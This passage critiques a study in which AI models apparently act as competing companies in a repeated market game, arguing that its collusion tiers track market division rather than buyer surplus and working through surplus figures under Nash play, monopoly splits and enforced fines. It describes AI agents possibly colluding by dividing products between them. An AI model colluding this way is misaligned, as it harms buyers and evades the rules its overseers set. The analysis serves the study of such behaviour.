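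A more basic problem is that the tiers measure market structure rather than the effect on buyers. Each company could make one product for 40 per unit and the other for 50, so specialisation also lowered production costs. At the Nash equilibrium, the companies together sell about 73 units of each product, and buyers get a surplus of 1,344 per product (a derived figure, like the other surplus figures here). If each company becomes the only seller of the product it makes more cheaply and sells the monopoly quantity of 60 units, the surplus falls to 900. Under the tier definitions this is severe collusion, and buyers lose a third of their surplus.

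However, in the earlier experiment on which the researchers based theirs, each company often ended up selling about 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other. That outcome also falls in the severe tier, but it gives buyers a surplus of 1,806, a third more than at the Nash equilibrium. The companies' profits suggest that something similar may have happened in the new runs. Without rules, their total profits equaled those from 27.6 rounds of Nash play (derivation). If the runs lasted at least 30 rounds, as the 30-round history given to the models suggests, the supposedly colluding companies earned less than they would have by competing.

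The enforced rules changed how the models behaved, but the effect on buyers depends on how much the companies were selling before. If fines moved the companies from the monopoly quantities to Nash play, buyers would gain 444 per product in every round, but if the companies started from 80 and 5 units, buyers would lose 462.
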